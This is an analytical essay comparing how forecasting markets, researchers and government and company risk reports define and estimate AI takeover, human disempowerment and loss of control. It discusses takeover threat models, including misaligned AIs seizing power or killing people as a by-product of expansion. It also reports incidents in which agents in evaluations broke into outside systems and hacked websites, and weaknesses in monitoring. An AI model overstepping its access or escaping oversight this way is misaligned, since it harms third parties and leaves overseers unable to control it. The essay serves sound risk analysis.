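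The question makes more sense as evidence about another outcome, which is how FRI intended it. The Metaculus series *Conditional Trees* (2024) pairs it with the question about extinction. Forecasters estimate the chance of extinction if administrative disempowerment happens and if it doesn't, and Metaculus later annuls the conditional forecast whose condition turned out to be false.

Another question from the study comes closer to describing AI that seeks power for itself. Manifold's *Before 2050, will an AI system be shut down due to exhibiting power-seeking behavior?* resolves "yes" only if developers try to disable or destroy an AI that cost at least $5 million to develop, after it has done something like autonomously taking control of a bank account or weapons. The tax authority's software wouldn't count, but neither would an AI that gained power without its developers noticing or trying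 to stop it. A "yes" may therefore show that people still had some control.

### Questions that count survivors

The extinction question in that series is Metaculus' *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000 individuals?* In January 2025, the median of 44 forecasts was 1%, while the mean was 19.1%. By October, 76 people had made forecasts and the median was 2%.

A mean that high requires some forecasters to be nearly certain of disaster. If a fifth of them answered 95% and everyone else 1%, the mean would be about 20%. Different readings of "disempowerment" can't explain the forecasters' disagreement, because the question doesn't use the word. The mean was also far above the median in AI Impacts' surveys, where different readings of the word could have contributed, but the Metaculus result shows that a large gap can appear without that ambiguity.

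This question resolves "no" if AI rules benevolently or if a takeover leaves at least 5,000 people alive. *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* (will_aldred, 2024) covers extinction within a much shorter period. The forecast from 142 people was 2% in October 2025. Its resolution also doesn't depend on who is in power, but it belongs to a Metaculus series, *Five Years After AGI* (2024), that covers the distribution of power separately. Most questions in the series assume that AGI hasn't caused extinction, and the introduction includes the question of whether AGI companies might hold much or all of the power.

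One question in Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2019) is whether an AI catastrophe, if one occurs, will reduce the human population by 95% or more. The median answer from 241 forecasters was 45%, with a spread from 13% to 86%. This is an estimate of how deadly an AI catastrophe would be, not how likely one is. At today's population, a 95% reduction would leave about 400 million people, so a "yes" is much more likely to be recorded here than on the question about 5,000 survivors. But a takeover that killed nobody would still not count.

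Counting deaths can also fail to separate killings by disobedient AI from killings by people using obedient AI. Manifold's *Does an AI disaster kill at least 10,000,000 people before 2040?* avoids this by excluding cases where an AI correctly follows orders from someone who people agree was authorized to give them. A similar clause in the question about administrative disempowerment would have excluded the tax authority.

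Metaculus' *Will transformative AI result in a singleton* (2023) concerns how power is distributed, regardless of how many people die. A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making authority at the top, as opposed to a multipolar world with several. The forecast from 59 people was 33%. A singleton could be ruled by an AI or by an elected world government. A world divided among several rival AIs would not be a singleton, even if humans had no power.

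### Markets that list outcomes one by one

Some markets list benevolent AI rule as a separate option. *Five Worlds of AI*, by the computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Boaz Barak, describes five possible futures without giving their probabilities, which users of both platforms later estimated. In one of these futures, Singularia, AIs become something like an alien civilization or a new species, but they act towards people as "benevolent gods" and provide unlimited abundance.

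| World | Manifold, December 2025 (77 traders) | Metaculus, July 2025 (230 forecasters) |
|---|---|---|
| AI-Fizzle: progress in AI runs out of steam | 10% | 11.8% |
| Futurama: AI transforms the economy but remains a tool | 36% | 27.1% |
| AI-Dystopia: AI remains a tool, but brings surveillance, job losses and rule by an elite | 9% | 24.7% |
| Singularia: AIs are in charge and treat people well | 38% | 20% |
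| Paperclipalypse: AIs cause human extinction or something similar | 7% | 16.5% |

Adding the last two rows gives the probability that AI ends up in charge, which is 45% on Manifold and 36.5% on Metaculus. The probability of a terrible outcome leaves out Singularia, which reduces the figures to 7% and 16.5%. Someone who thinks AI-Dystopia would be permanent and bad enough might include it too, which would raise them to 16% and about 41%. The two meanings of "disempowerment" can therefore give very different numbers, and on Metaculus, which one is larger depends on whether permanent rule by a few humans counts as a terrible outcome.

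The Metaculus version is due to resolve in 2050 and the Manifold version in 2150, so their forecasts aren't about quite the same thing. The list also has gaps. A misaligned takeover that leaves comfortable survivors fits none of the five worlds well, and one trader asked what happens if there are several gods and only some are benevolent.

Personal P(doom) markets are more explicit about value. P(doom) is a person's estimate of the probability of catastrophe, usually from AI. One Manifold user created *What's My P(doom) in 2025?* and promised to settle it at their own P(doom) at the start of that year. This avoids the problem with extinction, because traders only have to predict what a living person will believe.

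The creator first defined doom as extinction, but later changed it to any outcome where humans don't get long, fun lives and their deaths don't lead to other beings having such lives instead. Under the new definition, an unaligned superintelligence that kills everyone and does nothing worthwhile afterwards is doom, and the creator gave this an 87% chance. An aligned superintelligence that does nice things for people is "Not Doom" (1%), and so is a superintelligence that kills everyone but then fills the universe with wonder and happiness (0.1%).

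Another user asked how killing everyone could fail to be doom. The creator replied that it would be sad and wasteful, but that "doom" wasn't the right word if other beings had lives worth living. The user still called it doom, and compared it to colonizers who wipe out a people and then live better on their land. The creator's definition counts good lives whether or not the beings living them are human, which few survey respondents would guess from the word "extinction".

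The creator later reported that their probability of humanity losing control to unaligned superintelligence had risen, while their probability of doom had fallen. They now thought it more likely that such an AI would spare people, for instance by selling them to benevolent aliens.

Two other markets, both on Manifold, use very different standards for a good outcome. *If humanity is still alive in 2035, what will be the reason?* has an option called "Benign superintelligence". When asked, the creator said that this includes any superintelligence that leaves humanity alive, even a malign one that has killed many people. A trader called this "an incredibly low bar" and bought shares. *If Artificial General Intelligence has an okay outcome, what will be the reason?*, which has 559 traders, uses a higher standard. An okay outcome must achieve at least 20% of the value that the best possible use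 of superintelligence would have achieved, and people alive at the time must not die or suffer another awful fate. Someone who thinks self-government makes up half of that value could still call benevolent AI rule okay, because the other half could be enough to meet the 20% threshold.

| Test outcome | Five worlds | Personal P(doom) | Alive in 2035 | "Okay" outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2. Misaligned takeover with human survivors | No clear option | Not doom if the survivors have long, fun lives | "Benign" | Not okay if the AI wastes more than 80% of the possible value |
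| 3. Benevolent AI rule without consent | Singularia | Not doom | "Benign" | Okay, unless self-government is nearly all that matters |
| 4. Chosen handover | Singularia | Not doom | "Benign" | Okay, with the same exception |
| 5. Rule by a few people through obedient AI | AI-Dystopia, if the rulers do great harm | Depends on how people live | "Benign", if the AI is superintelligent | Depends on what the rulers value |

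Listing outcomes makes definitions easier to inspect, but it can influence the forecasts. The creator of the "okay" market warns that people tend to give an outcome more total probability when a list splits it into many versions. That market lists more than a dozen ways for things to go well. A list with one good future and a dozen kinds of disempowerment would probably push forecasts toward disempowerment.

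### Who would record the result after a takeover

If people survive a takeover, they could record a "yes", but the new ruler might not let them. One commenter on Manifold's *Which AI future will we get?*, another market on the five worlds, predicted that if AI-Dystopia came about, the market would be "forced to resolve as singularia". Another Manifold market is about how high experts in 2100 will think people's estimates of AI risk should have been in 2023. Its creator plans to settle it by polling philosophers, superforecasters, AI professionals and superintelligences. If AIs had taken power by then, those polled might include some of the AIs that took it.

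This possibility changes the incentives even when nobody dies. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance to benevolent AI rule, which would leave Metaculus alone, and a 10% chance to a hostile takeover that would shut it down. Their honest forecast for an AI takeover of either kind is 30%. But Metaculus could score the forecast only if the takeover was benevolent or didn't happen, so by the earlier formula the forecast with the highest expected score is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.7), or about 22%. Forecasters who care about points therefore have an incentive to give less weight to the worst takeovers.

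For especially important questions, Metaculus can appoint a Resolution Council, a person or group that decides the result. Many questions in Sempere's *AI safety forecasting questions*, a list that Open Philanthropy commissioned, rely on such a council where no other source could settle them.

A council can deal with cases that the criteria don't cover. If asked whether AI had taken power, it could look at the tax authority's frozen accounts and answer "no". It could also work out who actually governs a country where ministers sign whatever their AI advisers write, but that would take far longer than 15 minutes.

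A council would be less useful for deciding whether a takeover is permanent, since its members can't see the future any better than the forecasters can. Sempere raises a similar concern about a question on how much risk of extinction or permanent takeover comes from the first training run of a given size. A council could answer that question, but wouldn't necessarily know more than the forecasters did.

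A council also can't settle whether benevolent AI rule is bad enough to count without applying its own values. Unless it announces its interpretation in advance, forecasters have to guess. Suppose a forecaster gives benevolent AI rule a 30% chance and extinction 5%, and thinks the council is equally likely to count benevolent AI rule or not. Ignoring the problem of collecting on extinction, the forecaster should answer 0.5 × 30% + 5%, or 20%. Readers couldn't separate the forecaster's beliefs about AI from the guess about the council.

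If a council member is unavailable, Metaculus may choose a suitable replacement. This works when a member retires or dies, but after a hostile takeover, the staff choosing the replacement would be subject to the same ruler as the council.

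## Individual risk estimates that separate takeover from catastrophe

People who publish their own estimates don't need resolution criteria, and can give separate probabilities for loss of control and loss of value. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), AI insiders usually give a single P(doom), which some use to mean literal extinction and others use to include outcomes such as the collapse of civilization. Only a few researchers have published separate estimates.

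### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joe Carlsmith, who worked at Open Philanthropy, breaks one route to catastrophe by 2070 into six premises. He focuses on what he calls APS systems (advanced, planning, strategically aware). These AI systems outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and understand what power over people would let them do. Each probability in the table assumes that the premises above it are true.

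| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines: building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives: people have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment difficulty: it is much harder to build APS systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will, but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| High-impact failures: some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do, say, over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
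| Disempowerment: this power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe: the disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith's Disempowerment premise concerns control, while his Catastrophe premise concerns value. Loosely following Ord, he treats an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures civilization could realistically reach. His estimates imply a 5.4% chance of permanent disempowerment and a 5.1% chance of existential catastrophe, which he rounds to 5%. That leaves about 0.3 percentage points for futures in which AI permanently disempowers humanity without causing a catastrophe. This difference is much smaller than the uncertainty in his estimate, which he says moves between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he has been thinking about.

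Carlsmith's 95% is mostly a judgment about misaligned takeover rather than loss of control in general, because he has already excluded most of the cases in which losing control might not be a catastrophe. His earlier premises require AI systems to seek power in ways that nobody intended, because of problems with their objectives, which rules out a chosen handover. Benevolent AI rule is nearly ruled out too. An AI that shared people's values but seized power against its designers' wishes might qualify as seeking power in unintended ways, but it would also have to do something like $1 trillion of damage. Carlsmith also sets aside AI that empowers the wrong humans, which excludes rule by a few people through obedient AI.

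He acknowledges this restriction. He doesn't assume that humans should always keep power, and thinks sharing it with AI systems, especially conscious and cooperative ones, may turn out to be right. If so, he writes, "we want it to be a path we *chose*, on purpose".

Carlsmith also considers whether unintended disempowerment might fall short of a catastrophe. He writes that if one is optimistic about the future the AI systems would create, disempowerment "will come at a much lower cost to the future". Someone might be optimistic because they think that intelligent minds tend to end up with similar goals, that the AIs would be conscious and enjoy their existence, or that the AIs would be partly aligned. Carlsmith doubts that minds converge because some goals are objectively right. In his example, an AI built to lose at chess won't conclude, as it gets smarter, that winning is right. He finds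 other reasons for convergence, such as the benefits of cooperating, harder to assess, and says he hasn't thought very much about the Catastrophe premise.

In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. He gave no new numbers for the individual premises, so it is unclear whether the 95% changed. His probability of disempowerment must also have risen above 10%, because in his argument catastrophe requires disempowerment.

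Even Carlsmith's own report does not always separate disempowerment from catastrophe. An appendix shortens the argument to three premises, one of which is that misaligned systems will "disempower humans at a scale that constitutes existential catastrophe". The overall estimate is still about 5%, but the shorter version has no separate estimate for disempowerment.

### How bad would unintended disempowerment be?

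A dozen reviewers of Carlsmith's report gave their own probabilities, most of them premise by premise. The philosopher David Thorstad put the overall risk at 0.00002%, and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo put it at 65%. Both gave 98% to the Catastrophe premise, which holds that disempowering humanity would be a catastrophe. Their disagreement, a factor of about three million, was therefore entirely about whether AI would disempower humanity, which readers could not have learned from a single P(doom) for each reviewer.

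Excluding one reviewer who may have misread the Catastrophe premise, nine reviewers gave it a clear probability, with a median of 90%. Leopold Aschenbrenner (2021) gave the lowest, 50%, in *Alignment report reviewer questions*. His answers imply about a 1% chance of disempowerment and a 0.5% chance of catastrophe.

Aschenbrenner's first reason is that he thinks people would fight hard against an AI with terrible goals, and would probably win. An AI that ends up in power is therefore likely to be one that people didn't much mind, such as one that maximizes GDP, correctly understood, but neglects opera. He compares the likely result to a political party one dislikes winning power, and suspects that his real problem is with the word "disempowerment". His second reason is that the AI might have better values than we do. Evolution is a crude process and still produced a sophisticated morality,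 so he sees no reason why training an AI couldn't.

The GDP maximizer is hard to classify as either a misaligned takeover or a chosen handover, because people let it take over without really choosing it, and its goals are slightly wrong.

Carlsmith disagreed in replies that he added to Aschenbrenner's review. He thinks that in most worlds where AI disempowers everyone, people badly wanted to stop it and couldn't. He adds that an AI's goals don't have to be evil to ruin the future. They could be unrelated to what people care about, like maximizing clicks on a website, and an AI that pushed GDP to extremes would probably break the link between GDP and human welfare. Carlsmith granted that someone who is pessimistic enough about humanity's own prospects will see less at stake, like the pessimist in the discussion of Greaves's formula who called AI rule an improvement.

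Much of this dispute is about how easily people could stop a takeover, which also affects the Disempowerment premise. If people can stop any takeover they seriously object to, the takeovers that remain will be fairly mild. If they can't, a takeover is more likely to happen and more likely to be terrible. So the probability of a takeover and the probability that it would be terrible tend to rise and fall together, even though they are separate questions.

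Others have moral reasons for doubting that disempowerment would be a catastrophe. The philosopher Christian Tarsney, who gave the Catastrophe premise 80%, thought that in some disempowerment scenarios humans might have been wrong to withhold power from the AI systems. A commenter on a later essay of Carlsmith's didn't think it would be very bad in itself if AIs gradually acquired almost all wealth by competing lawfully. The commenter identified with a "sapient tribe" of humans and AIs, but conceded that a civilization of AIs without consciousness could be nearly worthless.

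### What superforecasters made of the same premises

Open Philanthropy also paid the forecasting company Good Judgment to have superforecasters review the argument. Twenty-one of them, ten with expertise in AI and eleven without, answered questions separately in September 2022. They then debated the questions as a team with other superforecasters, and everyone could update their forecasts in May 2023.

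| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters' median, September 2022 | Superforecasters' median, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 30% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
| Overall estimate | 5% | 0.3% | 1% |

Multiplying the medians from May 2023 gives a 10.4% chance of $1 trillion of damage, not far below Carlsmith's 13.5%. It also gives about 0.5% for disempowerment, about a tenth of his figure, and 0.2% for catastrophe, about a twenty-fifth of his figure. So most of the disagreement is about whether a very damaging failure would grow into a complete loss of control. Disagreement about whether losing control would be a catastrophe accounts for a further factor of 2.4.

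These products are only a rough guide, because group medians don't have to multiply the way one person's probabilities do. The median overall estimate was 1%, higher than the 0.5% found by multiplying the medians for disempowerment alone.

Taken literally, the 40% for the Catastrophe premise means the median superforecaster thought that if misaligned AI permanently disempowered nearly all of humanity, this would probably not be an existential catastrophe.

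The individual answers from September 2022 help explain how that could happen. Twenty people gave a usable number for the Catastrophe premise. Nine of them answered 95% or more, and seven answered 20% or less. The median was 20% for those with AI expertise and 96.5% for the others. The two groups were much closer on the Disempowerment premise, with medians of 13.5% and 10%, so they had similar expectations about losing control but very different views on whether it would be a catastrophe.

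However, some of the low answers may be mistakes. Three of the seven people who answered 20% or less gave a similar number for the overall risk, which should be much lower because it also depends on the other five premises. For example, one answered 6% for the Catastrophe premise and 5% overall. These three may have estimated the chance of a catastrophe without first assuming that AI had disempowered humanity. But two others who answered 20% multiplied the premises correctly, so misreading can't explain all the low answers.

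Carlsmith responded that he was less inclined to defer to the superforecasters on the Catastrophe premise because it is largely a matter of philosophy and ethics. This seems right, since a strong record of predicting elections and wars is weak evidence that someone can judge how valuable a future without human control would be.

Good Judgment also asked how likely it is, if AGI exists by 2070, that humanity will have gone extinct or had its potential "drastically curtailed" by 2200 because people lost control of the AGI. The median estimate in May 2023 was 6%. Loss of control counts only if it leads to one of these outcomes, so benevolent AI rule doesn't count unless it drastically curtails humanity's potential.

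### Samotsvety's two questions

Samotsvety (2022), a group of forecasters with strong track records, published two relevant forecasts from eleven of its members. The group combined the members' answers by dropping the highest and lowest and taking the geometric mean of the remaining odds. It also gave results for the five members who hadn't been heavily involved in effective altruism before joining.

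| Question | All eleven | The five | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI takeover by 2100, barring a catastrophe before APS systems exist | 25% | 14% | 3% to 91.5% |
| Existential catastrophe from AI, if someone develops AGI by 2070 | 38% | 23% | 4% to 98% |

In Carlsmith's argument, catastrophe can't be more likely than disempowerment, but here the forecast for catastrophe is higher than the one for takeover. This is partly because the catastrophe forecast assumes AGI arrives by 2070, and partly because it covers AI catastrophes other than takeover. Eli Lifland, who collected the forecasts, wrote that these other catastrophes made a real difference to his answer, though he gave most weight to takeover. In his review of Carlsmith's report, Lifland gave 30% to existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 and 35–40% to any existential catastrophe involving AI, so the other catastrophes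 added only 5 to 10 points.

Samotsvety did not publish a definition of "misaligned AI takeover" with its forecasts. The term "APS" comes from Carlsmith, and most of the forecasters had read or at least skimmed his report, which the group discussed over several weeks, so they presumably had something like his unintended disempowerment in mind. "Misaligned" excludes a handover to AIs that share people's values, and it normally excludes benevolent AI rule too, but the question doesn't require the takeover to be permanent or to destroy most of the future's value.

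The newsletter Future Matters nonetheless reported the 25% as a forecast of "existential catastrophe via misaligned AI takeover". The distinction between takeover and catastrophe hardly matters with Carlsmith's 95%, because a 25% chance of takeover then means about a 24% chance of catastrophe, but with the superforecasters' 40% it would mean only a 10% chance.

### Christiano's three totals

Paul Christiano, whose essay supplied two of the scenarios in Clarke and colleagues' survey, published separate estimates in 2023 because people kept confusing his answers to different questions. He gave a 22% chance of AI takeover. He also gave a 20% chance that most humans die within ten years of the arrival of powerful AI, which he defined as AI that makes human labor obsolete, and a 46% chance that humanity irreversibly messes up its future within the same period.

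| Outcome | Probability | Part in which most humans die within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% | 11% |
| No takeover, but most humans die for another reason, such as a more destructive war | 9% | 9% |
| Neither, but humanity ruins its future in another way, such as a permanent dystopia or unwise commitments | 15% | 0% |
| Total | 46% | 20% |

The totals for takeover and mass death are almost the same, but they cover mostly different futures, with only 11 percentage points in common. In more than half of the 46%, most people are still alive ten years after powerful AI arrives, so a question about mass death would miss those futures. A question about AI takeover would miss 24 of the 46 points, including any permanent human-run dictatorship.

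Christiano defines a takeover as a world that AI systems govern because people failed to build AI that shares their values or cares a lot about helping them. This definition excludes benevolent AI rule and a handover to AIs that share people's values. He says a takeover might not be a terrible future, though he expects it to be pretty bad on average because humanity would have given up control over its destiny.

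Even so, the 46% includes the full 22% for takeover. Christiano therefore gives a probability for catastrophe without takeover but not for takeover without catastrophe, whereas Carlsmith does the reverse. A commenter on Christiano's post also counted every takeover as doom, giving 24% for takeover and 31% for doom, but thought that many humans would live pretty reasonable lives in about half of the takeovers.

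Christiano warned readers not to take the figures too seriously. He said they had half a significant figure, and that he might answer 50% one day and 33% or 66% another. How he breaks down the risk is more useful than the exact numbers.

In *AI Reference Classes* (2023), Zachary Freitas Groff reached a similar ordering by a different method. He looked for past events that an AI takeover or AI-caused extinction might resemble, including the effects of intelligent species on others and earlier alleged threats to human survival. From these, he estimated that AGI's expected degree of control over the world was far greater than the probability of human extinction, with existential risk, including permanent disempowerment, in between. He called the exercise rough and encouraged readers to adjust the results. Measuring control by degree avoids having to decide exactly when a takeover has happened,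 but an average doesn't distinguish a likely gain of some power from a small chance of gaining all of it.

### How many people would survive a takeover

Ryan Greenblatt objected that FRI's definition covered only a quarter of the catastrophe he expected from takeover. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, from autumn 2025, he guesses that if misaligned AIs take over, the expected death toll is about half of the people alive at the time, and the chance of human extinction is about 25%.

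Greenblatt argues that AIs with all the power and no interest in human survival would probably kill everyone as a by-product of industrial expansion, perhaps by boiling the oceans. But sparing people would probably delay that expansion by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources the AIs could eventually reach, so even a very slight motive to do so might be enough. The AIs might care about people a little, or expect other powerful beings, such as aliens, to reward them for sparing humanity. Greenblatt puts the chance of at least a slight motive at around 85%, and the chance that it wouldn't be enough at around 20%, for instance because the AIs are impatient or competing with each other.

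He then estimates the chance of extinction from three causes:

- about 15% from industrial expansion;
- about 4% from AIs that want to kill people or change them beyond recognition;
- about 5% from the takeover itself, if industrial expansion doesn't cause extinction, since killing people may help AIs gain or keep power.

Together these come to about 25%. In the other 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die, so the expected share of people who die is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35, or about 51%.

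One reader of Greenblatt's notes for Redwood Research accepted the structure of the argument but put the chance that AIs would care even slightly about keeping people alive at no more than 10–15%. The reader reasoned that making an AI care about humans in the right way would require alignment to go very well, in which case there probably wouldn't be a takeover. Another commenter put expected deaths after a takeover at about 89%. They thought people would fight back, so either relatively few would die or everyone would.

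Greenblatt thinks the death toll shouldn't much change what people do about AI risk, because even if everyone survived a takeover, they would still be disempowered and the future would probably be much less good. His estimate of deaths therefore doesn't measure how much value a takeover would destroy.

He also uses "takeover" more narrowly than his criticism of FRI might suggest. The AIs have to seize effectively all power, and power they acquire through deals with humans that they mostly honor doesn't count. That seems to exclude the peaceful scenario in which AIs earn most of the world's resources, which he had told FRI was an existential catastrophe. His 50% and 25% estimates therefore shouldn't be applied to every way humans might lose control.

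The table compares the definitions that go with these numbers.

| Outcome | Carlsmith's Disempowerment premise | Christiano's takeover | Greenblatt's takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2. Misaligned takeover with human survivors | Counts | Counts | Counts, unless the AIs gained power through deals they mostly honored |
| 3. Benevolent AI rule without consent | Counts only if the AI sought power in unintended and very damaging ways | Does not count | Unclear, since the AI shares human values but may defy its developer |
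| 4. Chosen handover | Does not count | Does not count | Does not count |
| 5. Rule by a few people through obedient AI | Does not count | Does not count, but could be part of the other 15% | Does not count |

None of the three clearly includes benevolent AI rule, so none of their loss-of-control estimates covers everything that a wording based only on control would.

### Extinction as a share of doom

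Other people have estimated extinction and doom separately without estimating takeover. According to a reader of Christiano's post, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, put P(doom) at about 12% on the podcast *Doom Debates*, and extinction by 2050 at 9% or more. Extinction by 2050 would then make up at least three quarters of Buterin's P(doom). The reader put doom at 60% and extinction by 2050 at 10%, a share of one sixth. Christiano gives no separate estimate for extinction, but he assigns only 20 of his 46 percentage points to outcomes in which most humans die, so extinction's share within his ten-year period can't be above 43%.

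Another writer instead separates the risks by cause. They estimate a 2.6% chance of misaligned AI "killing or disempowering everyone" and about an 8% chance of people using AI to cause extinction or permanent disempowerment in other ways. They also think most of the value at stake will be lost in ways other than AI causing extinction. Someone could therefore halve their extinction estimate after reading Greenblatt and still expect humanity to lose most of its future because of AI.

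## Loss of control in official and company risk reports

Governments and AI companies seldom use the word "disempowerment" when they write about AI risks. They usually say "loss of control", which roughly means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), for instance, has a section on assessing loss-of-control risk. Such documents generally give no probability that humanity will permanently lose control of its future. Officials define a danger so that people can monitor it, and companies rate it in words such as "low".

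### Three official definitions

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, is the closest thing governments have to a shared account of AI's dangers. Countries at an AI summit in Bletchley, UK, commissioned the series, and 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated someone to its advisory panel. According to a summary by the security association ASIS International, the report defines loss of control as a situation in which at least one AI system operates beyond anyone's control and regaining control is expensive or impossible.

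The 2025 edition described AI systems outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. The newer wording refers to the cost of regaining control, so it now clearly covers a loss that people could reverse only by, say, shutting down much of the internet for a month. Neither version requires the loss to be permanent or harmful, so an aligned AI that nobody can overrule meets the definition, however well it governs. But the definition doesn't apply if a few people rule through obedient AI, because those people control it.

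According to Computer Weekly, the report's experts judged in February 2026 that AI systems could not yet bring about such scenarios, and that there was too little evidence to tell when or how they might become able to. This judgment covers capabilities at that time and includes no probability for the future.

The EU's definition comes from the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). The European Commission describes the code as a voluntary tool that helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act. The code's safety chapter applies only to the few companies that provide the most advanced models. Georgetown University's CSET explains that these companies must always assess four risks, one of which is loss of control. The code leaves the companies to estimate how likely and how severe each risk is, and they keep adding safeguards until they find it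 acceptable.

Samwald and colleagues describe loss of control as people no longer being able to reliably steer, change or switch off a model. A loss lasting only an afternoon would fit this description. They list misalignment as a possible cause but not a condition, so an aligned AI that nobody can overrule would also qualify. The description doesn't require harm either, although loss of control appears in a list of "systemic" risks, a term the AI Act ties to large-scale effects.

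Harm is essential in California's SB 53 (2025), the state's law on the most advanced models. Under this law, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property damage or loss, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things in that incident:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
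- carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight;
- evade "the control of its frontier developer or user".

Whether the loss of control is permanent doesn't matter here. A benevolent AI that took power without hurting anyone would have evaded control, but on the natural reading it would not have caused a catastrophe. A lawyer might disagree, because the law counts lost property as well as damaged property, and an AI that took over the world's data centers would deprive their owners of property worth far more than $1 billion.

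SB 53 also differs from the international report in that it refers to an AI evading its developer's control, while the report refers to AI outside anyone's control. An AI that escaped its developer and then took orders from a foreign army would have evaded its developer's control but would still be under the army's.

| Definition | Must it be permanent? | Must harm follow? | 3. Benevolent AI rule without consent | 4. Chosen handover | 5. Rule by a few people through obedient AI |
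|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | No, but regaining control must be very costly or impossible | No | Counts | Counts if people can't easily take control back | Does not count |
| EU code of practice | No | Not in the definition itself | Counts | Counts, unless "losing" control excludes giving it away | Does not count |
| California's SB 53 | No | Yes, above a set threshold | Counts only if the takeover does enough damage | Does not count, since the AI evades nobody | Counts only under another heading, such as help with weapons |

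An incident from July 2026 shows how much these definitions differ. OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face's systems. The agents did things nobody at OpenAI wanted, so people had arguably lost the ability to steer them reliably, which would fit the EU code's definition. But OpenAI could presumably still shut them down without great expense, in which case the incident does not meet the international report's definition. It would reach California's threshold for catastrophe only if the damage exceeded $1 billion, and it was clearly not the permanent disempowerment of humanity.

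### What Anthropic means by "low"

Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* rates the risk of catastrophic harm from "misalignment in high-stakes settings" as low. Anthropic published the report on August 14, and it covers the period to July 15 (The Next Web, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). The rating mainly concerns two models, Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2. The assessment covers ways these models could make their successors misaligned, but it doesn't forecast what later models will do for other reasons.

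The danger is that an AI working inside an organization could tamper with the organization's systems or decisions, making serious harm more likely later. Anthropic considers eight ways this could happen, from undermining safety research to undermining decisions in major governments.

Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) covers a similar danger under the name "sabotage". In it, Anthropic says it prioritizes cases that could raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe by half or more. If someone puts that likelihood at 10%, sabotage of this kind would raise it to at least 15%. If they also think there is a 1% chance of such sabotage, and that it would raise the likelihood to exactly 15%, it adds only 0.05 percentage points to their estimate. They could reasonably call the risk from sabotage low while still putting the likelihood of a catastrophe at about 10%.

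Anthropic also reserves "catastrophic risk" for much larger harms than California does. In February it said that it was using the term in its plain meaning, for dangers such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems", and that it would address SB 53's thresholds in separate documents. A model that escaped control and seriously injured 51 people could count as a catastrophe under California law but not in Anthropic's report.

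For August, Anthropic broke the risk down more formally. It considers misalignment that it already knows about, unknown misalignment that would show up in a wide range of situations, and unknown misalignment that would show up only in particular ones. For each kind,

risk = P(it occurs) × E[harm | it occurs] × share of the harm that safeguards don't prevent

and the total is the sum of the three. The result is an expected amount of harm, not the probability of an event. If total catastrophe counts as 100 units of harm, a 0.1% chance of total catastrophe and a 1% chance of something a tenth as bad both come to 0.1 units. Even with numbers in place of Anthropic's verbal ratings, the total alone wouldn't reveal the chance of permanent disempowerment.

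The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, calls this breakdown an accounting identity, true by definition but of little use unless someone can measure its terms. He also doubts that ruling out eight chosen pathways rules out the others.

Anthropic's definition of misalignment is partly value-based. Anthropic calls a computation inside a model misaligned if it could influence the output and "a reasonable person with full understanding of the situation" would consider it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the model's constitution, which is Anthropic's statement of how its models should behave. An AI that seized power to rule kindly would be misaligned if the constitution forbids this, even if its other values matched people's. But its rule would add to the risk only if someone judged the result a catastrophic harm. If people chose to hand power to an AI, that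 would probably not involve misalignment.

Anthropic rated the risk "very low but not negligible" in February and had raised that rating by August. When it released Claude Fable 5.1, it attributed the change to greater uncertainty after companies disclosed incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. The rating rose even though Anthropic had narrowed the definition in one respect. In February, it counted harm that AI caused inadvertently, including through innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations, but by August it had excluded honest mistakes.

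### METR's review

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the August rating on behalf of METR, a group that evaluates the dangers of advanced AI. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk had been low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

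The review, published in October, was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions before publication.

Anthropic's models had unintended internet access in 141,006 evaluation runs, and in three incidents they hacked real websites. Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records, which gives Mowshowitz reason to doubt the monitoring.

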